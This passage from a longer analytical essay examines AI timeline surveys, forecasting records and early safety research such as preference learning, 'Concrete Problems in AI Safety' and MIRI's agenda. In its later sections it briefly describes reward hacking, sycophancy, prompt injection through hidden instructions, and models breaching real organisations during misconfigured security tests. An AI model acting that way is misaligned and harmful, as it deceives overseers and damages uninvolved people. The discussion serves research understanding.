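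Advocates who want the public to care about AI may have reason to talk less about extinction anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when people hear how it affects jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that extinction is hard to engage with because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. If that is right, a distant catastrophe will attract less public concern than nearer harms, and research on it will depend more on specialists and patient funders than on popular demand.

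## The 2016 poll of AI fellows and the surveys after it

How long research can safely wait depends on the chance that dangerous AI arrives early, and one way to estimate that chance is to ask AI researchers. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought people would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

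| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, in an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That covered the last two answers, which 92.5 percent of the fellows had chosen. He concluded that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat.

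The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, leaned towards later dates than other experts. Etzioni's reading therefore treated both men's forecasts as evidence against their own views. By the same logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the poll could equally have produced the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence inevitable. That headline would overstate the result a little, because someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

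Other people who called for safety research also expected a long wait. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), both authors expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research, because they thought a good outcome would take several decades of work.

The answer "more than 25 years" also covers a wide range of views, from someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 to someone who expects it in 3000. Because each fellow could give only one answer, a fellow could choose this one and still see a good chance of an earlier arrival. For example, a fellow who thinks the chance is the same every year, and that superintelligence is as likely as not within 40 years, would choose "more than 25 years" while believing there was a 35 percent chance of superintelligence within 25.

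The poll is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the field thought superintelligence was imminent. None of the 80 fellows expected it within ten years, so anyone who had learned from the newspapers of 2016 that it was coming soon held a view the field did not share.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and described his own data as unique. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements, and did not defend inferring "not a threat" from "more than 25 years".

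### What a forecast of AI is worth

The fellows' expertise in AI does not mean they could predict when superintelligence would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which Brooks cited in 2014, examined 95 predictions and found that experts contradicted one another considerably and that new predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is suspicious. If people in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all say "twenty years", they cannot all be reporting what they know about the remaining work. A twenty-year prediction is near enough to interest an audience, and few people will remember to check it when the time comes.

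Their other finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt that experts forecast AI better than other people, but Grace's correction does not show that they do.

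Another weakness of the dataset is that most of its predictions come from people who chose to publish one. People who expect human-level AI in 20 years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 90. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed computer scientists instead of waiting for them to volunteer predictions. His survey covered about ten times as many people as there are known public predictions from before 1980. Most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted his whole survey as a single prediction. The familiar claim that AI researchers have always said "twenty years" therefore partly reflects which researchers people hear from.

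Sceptics as well as enthusiasts have made wrong predictions about AI. In a talk on the study, Armstrong recalled that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected to get close to human-level AI in a few months of work. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong advised widening the error bars. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh used both cases as examples and again argued for greater uncertainty in every kind of prediction.

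Wider error bars usually make early dates for AGI more likely as well as late ones, so they do not support the claim that AGI is centuries away.

### The surveys from 2013 to 2024

Large surveys don't rely on volunteers who want to publicise a date, but they have other problems. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI authors. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

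AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table gives the dates by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

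| Survey | Respondents | Level of AI | 50% date | 50% date for automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | About 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2059 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |

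The 2016 date for occupations is the median of the individual answers, while AI Impacts calculated the later dates by combining each respondent's full range of dates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but a later paper on the same data implies 2060.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only two years closer. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. The date then moved about 12 years closer in a little over one year, during which ChatGPT was released, in November 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, and the wider sample could explain some of that change. It can't explain why the date moved a further five years closer between 2023 and 2024, because AI Impacts used the same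 six both times.

Two differences may explain why Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 is earlier than the next three. Their survey asked when machines could do most professions at a typical human level, which is a much lower bar than doing every task at lower cost. Some of their respondents were also attending a conference on AGI, which suggests some belief that AGI is possible. The most cited authors, of whom 29 replied, gave a later median of 2050.

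These dates are for HLMI, whereas Etzioni asked about superintelligence. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Dafoe and their colleagues asked the 2016 respondents what would happen after HLMI. The median answer was a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Half of the respondents also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct. A person could therefore expect HLMI in 2045 and superintelligence in the 2070s, and would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question.

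### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 survey it was 56 years later.

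Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, found this gap the strangest part of the survey. He asked whether respondents really expected people to build AI that did everything better and then do very little with it for generations. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap either, but suggested that differences in the questions' definitions and wording were part of the answer. Perhaps "task" makes a researcher think of benchmarks, where progress has been fast, and "occupation" of a nurse or a plumber. The form of the question also matters, since respondents gave later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

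Two versions of nearly the same question produced dates half a century apart, so neither date deserves much trust. Researchers apparently build a forecast from whatever the question brings to mind rather than reporting one they had already settled on. This weakens any argument that needs a precise date, such as the claim that AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

The case against "centuries" is less affected. Even if a sceptic ignores the HLMI answers and uses only the later date, 2098, that is 72 years away, and respondents thought full automation was as likely to come before it as after. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the median respondent who was asked with the wording that produces the latest dates put a 10 percent chance on full automation within 50 years, 50 percent within 100 and 90 percent within 200, which left only a 10 percent chance that it would take more than two centuries.

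### What researchers say about safety research

The surveys' questions about safety are more directly relevant to the too-far-off argument than their forecast dates are, because premise 1 alone implies nothing about research. Support for safety research has grown, mostly early on.

| Survey | Share who wanted safety research given more priority |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 68% |
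| AI Impacts, 2022 | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 72% |

The 2019 figure is from Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The increase from 47 to 68 percent came while the expected date of HLMI barely changed. Researchers evidently did not have to believe that AGI was close to want more work on safety.

But the respondents may not have been thinking of AGI. Zhang and colleagues described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Somebody who works on medical imaging could support all of that without thinking about superintelligence. Portfolio reported that in the 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with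 badly set goals. Portfolio also cited a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

The 2016 survey came closest to testing the too-far-off argument. Grace and colleagues showed respondents part of an argument Russell had published on Edge in reply to Brooks, and asked whether the problem it described was important. About 70 percent said it was at least moderately important. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, about 63 percent said it was less valuable or much less valuable.

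This is the best survey evidence the sceptics have. Most respondents accepted that the problem was real but thought other work should come first, which is close to what Andrew Ng had said a year earlier. However, the question was about how valuable the work was compared with work on other problems. A researcher who thinks a hundred other problems are more pressing can still want a few people to work on this one, and nearly half of all respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had at the time.

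AI Impacts also asked about the risk of catastrophe, which Etzioni had left out. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The median answer to the standard version of the question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year before. If a 10 percent chance of catastrophe counts as a threat, "Few believe AI is a threat" is a poor description of these researchers.

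Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people for the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI could cause it. He has a point, since a person who has never considered a danger may hesitate to write zero when asked for a number. This objection applies less to the questions about priority, which do not ask for a probability of extinction.

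### Forecasts in 2026

The 2024 survey was more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published it. Several groups have produced newer forecasts, which differ from one another more than the surveys do.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so without that assumption the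 experts' 50 percent date would be later. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, give much earlier dates. In July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question is harder and includes a robotics test in which the system has to assemble a model car from written instructions, so some of the four-year gap may come from the difficulty with hands that Brooks described. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2031 for the harder question in December 2024, so the forecast moved roughly a year later during a period of rapid progress.

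The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecasts most often. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In December 2025 it published the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group had become less confident that AI would speed up AI research before that point.

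The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. One reason was that the group now thought METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Another was Kokotajlo's judgement, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, that such a system would need to complete tasks lasting one year of human work 80 percent of the time, rather than the three years he had assumed. In August the group found a second way to make the forecast, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates only slightly earlier.

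The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

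Most of the group's methods pointed to 2027, and one gave the middle of 2028. But the methods are not independent, because they mostly extend recent trends, many of them inside a single company, and one report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The forecasters wrote the update quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worried that some people were overreacting.

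The group's forecasts are imprecise, having moved several years later in one winter and several years earlier by the next. But even its most cautious dates are far earlier than 2300, the sort of date a sceptic who expects centuries has in mind. In the winter of 2025–26, Eli Lifland's latest median for AI better than top human experts at virtually everything was 2035.

### Where forecasters were too slow

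Researchers will not know for decades whether most of these dates are right, but they can check forecasts of smaller steps. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models were doing so by about the end of 2022. They expected machines to drive lorries better than people by 2027, which still looks too early for lorries in general. They also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive.

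In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts on AI gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, because events with an 8.6 percent chance do happen, but the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on this question.

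The institute's 2026 panel may be making a similar mistake. When the survey began on 20 April, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the average pace between 2019 and 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months, which would give 6 hours by the end of the year.

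The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious. They did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, so they apparently expected each doubling after 2026 to take about three years. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks in 2028 and the public in 2037. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or electricity, but the trend up to 2026 showed none. The institute wrote in another report that year, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

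Experts also disagree a good deal, which a median doesn't show. In 2025 the institute's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. It is too soon to say which experts were right, because mathematicians will need time to examine the result and the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

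Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts made for 2025 and found that forecasters had overshot on some benchmarks. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to make the bolder benchmark forecasts. The review also explained that a missed benchmark forecast may be weak evidence about AGI, because two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks that benchmarks measure something important.

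AI Futures made the clearest recent underestimate, even though its timelines are among the shortest. In August 2026, even its boldest forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. The group calculated from METR's report that the factor was 1.7. If METR's estimate is wrong, the forecast may have been fine.

### How much probability is left for "centuries"

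The published figures can be turned into rough probabilities for the 10, 25 and 100 years from late 2026. The first two rows take their 10 percent dates from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and their 50 percent dates from the 2024 survey. Both rows assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

| Forecast | Next 10 years | Next 25 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | Between 10% and 50% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
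| AI researchers, all occupations automatable | About 10% | Between 10% and 50% | More than 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | Less than 40% | About 40% | At least 80% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 10 percent dates of 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for all occupations. None of the rows comes close to supporting Brooks's "few hundred years" as the experts' typical view. Even the most sceptical row, the middle one, gives a chance of about one in ten within a decade.

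There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. In 2023 it checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to answer, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But it could only compare characteristics it could look up, not opinions. Dietterich, who was invited in 2023, declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the survey makes researchers look more worried than they are, and perhaps more impatient for AGI.

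Other biases point the opposite way. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and leading AI companies now publish fewer, so it probably reaches too few of the people who work on the most advanced systems. The 2016 median also depended on the mix of countries, since Asian respondents expected HLMI in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74.

A new poll offers weak evidence of how far opinion has moved since Etzioni's. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 12.7 percent thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5 percent of Etzioni's fellows. The two groups are hardly comparable, since Etzioni's consisted of eminent senior scientists, while the newer one included people who had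 contributed to a preprint, and 5.9 percent of the newer group believed that superintelligence already existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that 69.6 percent thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough. Many researchers evidently believe both that a fundamental discovery is missing and that someone may make it within 25 years, a combination that is hard to reconcile with Brooks's reasoning in 2014.

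A sceptic can respond by giving the surveys very little weight. Suppose she thinks there is only a one in five chance that such forecasts contain any information, and is otherwise certain that AGI will not arrive before 2100. If she uses the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 40 percent by 2050, she should still put the chance of AGI by then at 8 percent. To get below 1 percent, she would have to think there is less than a one in forty chance that the forecasts contain any information, and otherwise be certain of her own view. The poor record of AI forecasting counts against that certainty, as it did against Brooks's.

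## What early safety research produced

Premise 3, that nobody can usefully work on the danger yet, can be checked against the work of researchers who tried anyway. Its defenders reasonably argue that a safety measure has to fit a particular machine, and that in 2015 nobody knew whether advanced AI would come from neural networks, programs that reason in logic, or something no one had thought of. If there are ten equally plausible designs and a safety method suits only one, there is a 90% chance that the researchers who developed it solved the wrong problem, and they may not find out until advanced AI is built.

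The argument is much weaker against a method that would suit seven of the ten designs. Early research should therefore last better if it assumes less about the machine. This can be tested on three lines of work that began between 2014 and 2017, when most AI researchers thought the technology was decades away, as the 2016 surveys showed.

### A small field

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Brooks had complained a few months earlier about alarm from people outside AI, but Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk pointing to the leading AI researchers who had signed an open letter calling for such work. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, most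 of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that by July it had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. Nearly $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* called AI safety research a "nascent field". MIRI's finances fit that description, since the $500,000 grant it announced the following year was the largest it had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

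These sums matter to the second half of premise 3, that the effort would do more good elsewhere. NASA's test on the asteroid Dimorphos cost more than forty times as much as the 37 grants, so the early research did not take much money away from other problems.

### Learning what people prefer

Russell worried that a formula for success might leave out something people value. One answer is to have the machine learn the formula from people's choices instead of having someone write it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried this at OpenAI and DeepMind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Someone normally has to write the rule that assigns the reward. That rule is hard to specify for a task like scrambling eggs, even though people can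 easily recognise the result.

Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The program acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software selects pairs of video clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its predictions supply the reward in step 1.

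The reward model gives each clip a score. If clips A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73 percent. If the person picks B, training adjusts the two scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because they make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the 73 percent to 71.

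The main obstacle was that a program may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. A reward model replaced human judgment most of the time, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program learned nearly as well from 700 human comparisons as it would have from the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the program improved at most of them, but it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

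The method failed when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, because the reward model then captured only part of what mattered. In *Pong*, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. This was a harmless case of the fault Russell had described. The team found that people have to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changes.

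Other researchers had trained simpler systems from preferences years before, and the formula for comparisons dates from 1952. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a paper on a related method, which infers the reward from demonstrations of a task. Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI, but safety researchers later took up the method he had helped develop.

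Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models and built a prototype in mid-2017, but the models of the time were too weak for it to look promising. A team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving completed a first version in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and OpenAI used it on the models that led to ChatGPT. Developers start with a model trained on a great deal of text and usually show it examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of written replies instead of video clips, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. This became a standard way to train chat models. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

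The 2017 paper came out in the same month as the key paper behind large language models, so Christiano and colleagues cannot have designed their method for the models that made it famous. The method carried over to them because it requires only a system that learns from rewards and a person who can tell which of two results is better. This is strong evidence against the claim that safety research must wait for the final design. But the method moved from one kind of neural network to another within a few years, a much shorter step than from the networks of 2017 to an unknown machine in 2300.

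### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Christiano was a co-author, and Dario Amodei now heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper's running example was a household cleaning robot (*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). The table groups the problems by cause, as the paper did, and gives an example of each.

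| Cause | Problem | Example with a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | It earns points for seeing no dirt, so it covers its camera |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable supervision | Its owner cannot inspect every room after every clean |
| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
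| Faulty learning | Distributional shift | It learned in houses and behaves badly in a factory |

Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem from the list that later appeared in widely used systems. Ten years later, Chen and colleagues included it, under the same name, among ten failures they tried to fix in language models. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing it in reinforcement learning was still difficult and could become harder.

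Side effects are also no longer limited to examples like a broken vase. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the models had broken into real organisations because the tests were misconfigured. This was a side effect because it harmed people who had nothing to do with the task. But like most real failures, it does not fit neatly into one category. It also resembles distributional shift, since the test did not match its designers' description, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

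Researchers have made some progress on side effects in small simulations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the 2016 paper a landmark, describes a test in which a program has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in ways it cannot undo. It also describes a method that avoids some side effects by treating the stated reward as incomplete. But designers cannot write a penalty for every possible side effect, so a machine would have to know how much everything around it matters compared with its task.

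The meaning of scalable supervision has changed since 2016, when the problem was that checking a machine's work cost too much and the reward model was a partial answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the similar term "scalable oversight" for the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people. Hiring more people to compare answers helps with the first problem but not the second, because people may be unable to tell which answer is better. Safe exploration matters less for a chatbot that does most of its learning before anyone uses it, but it matters again when developers train agents that can act on real computers.

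A sceptic can point to what the 2016 list left out. Of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, only reward hacking shares its name with a problem on that list. Sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, is arguably related to reward hacking, since a model can earn approval by agreeing with people. But prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, is possible only when machines read documents and follow instructions in ordinary language, so researchers thinking about cleaning robots were unlikely to prepare a defence against it. The 2016 paper described general kinds of failure better than it predicted particular ones.

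### Mathematics for a machine nobody had designed

MIRI shared the sceptics' premise but concluded that research was warranted now. In its 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI accepted that smarter-than-human systems might be "many decades away" and that little was known about their design. It therefore proposed to study idealised agents, because a theorem about every good reasoner would hold whether engineers built the machine from neural networks or from logic. Idealised agents are mathematical descriptions of a reasoner rather than programs anyone could run.

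Soares and Fallenstein divided the work in their agenda into six topics. One was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to check. Someone who cannot calculate the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. Another topic, Vingean reflection, is named after Vernor Vinge and is about how a machine could have grounds to trust a more capable successor whose actions it cannot predict. The others were decision theory, how a machine should model a world that contains it, how to make its mistakes correctable, and how to specify what people value.

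Open Philanthropy arranged reviews of five of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) best results from 2015 and 2016. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to help if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", partly because MIRI had been early to explain the problem of aligning machines with human values and was adding to the supply of researchers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

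That year MIRI began a second, more ambitious programme to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory.

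This verdict covers only the programme that MIRI began in 2017 and kept mostly private, though people sometimes apply it to everything MIRI did. MIRI also kept publishing mathematical work on agents, including a theory of how to reason when none of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. But in its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was required, "including at MIRI", and that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

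The sceptics' best case is that capable people spent years on foundations for a machine that developers then built another way, a risk that an outside review had warned of in 2016. But Soares gave another reason for stopping: the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. If such research takes several decades, MIRI began too late rather than too early. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, and few people have attempted the research. One reader of the 2024 update guessed that only ten to twenty had developed original approaches to the problem, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed it was unnecessary.

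MIRI would also dispute that the other two lines of work did much better. It thinks most research in the field has avoided the central problem of how to align a system much smarter than its makers. By that standard, a method that makes a chatbot more helpful has not yet been tested on that problem.

### Safer or more useful

Some people who worry about AI think preference learning did harm. They argue that a chatbot that answers the question is a better product than one that rambles, and that better products attract investment, which speeds up the development of dangerous systems. In an online debate with Christiano after ChatGPT's release, one critic credited most of the chatbot's success to preference learning and estimated that it had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

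Christiano replied that people were mainly surprised by how good language models had already become, and that ChatGPT let them see this in a convenient form. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. The two also disagreed about a pair of earlier OpenAI models, only one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning from preferences. Christiano saw a modest difference between them and others saw a large one, but the models may also have learned from different text, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

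The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano guessed that it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times more harmful than average because more of it went directly towards AGI, which would raise the estimate to at most ten weeks. These are guesses, and they leave out the critic's worry that ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft, which could matter more than the money. But a method that makes models much easier to direct could justify bringing AGI forward by ten weeks.

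It is also unclear how much credit or blame the 2017 team deserves. Given the earlier research, someone else would probably have scaled up preference learning before long. If so, the team mainly made it happen sooner, which reduces both the good and the harm they did. This hardly matters for premise 3, because the work was possible whoever did it.

The practical results came from experiments on existing systems, which is the most awkward objection for advocates of early research. Christiano partly agrees. He expects most effective safety work to come when researchers can study systems much closer to being dangerous, but he argues that people have to build the simple solutions first to see how they fail. The 2017 paper also gave concern about machines with the wrong objectives as one reason for the research, citing Bostrom and Russell, so thinking about a distant danger had helped the team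 choose what to work on.

### Automated safety researchers

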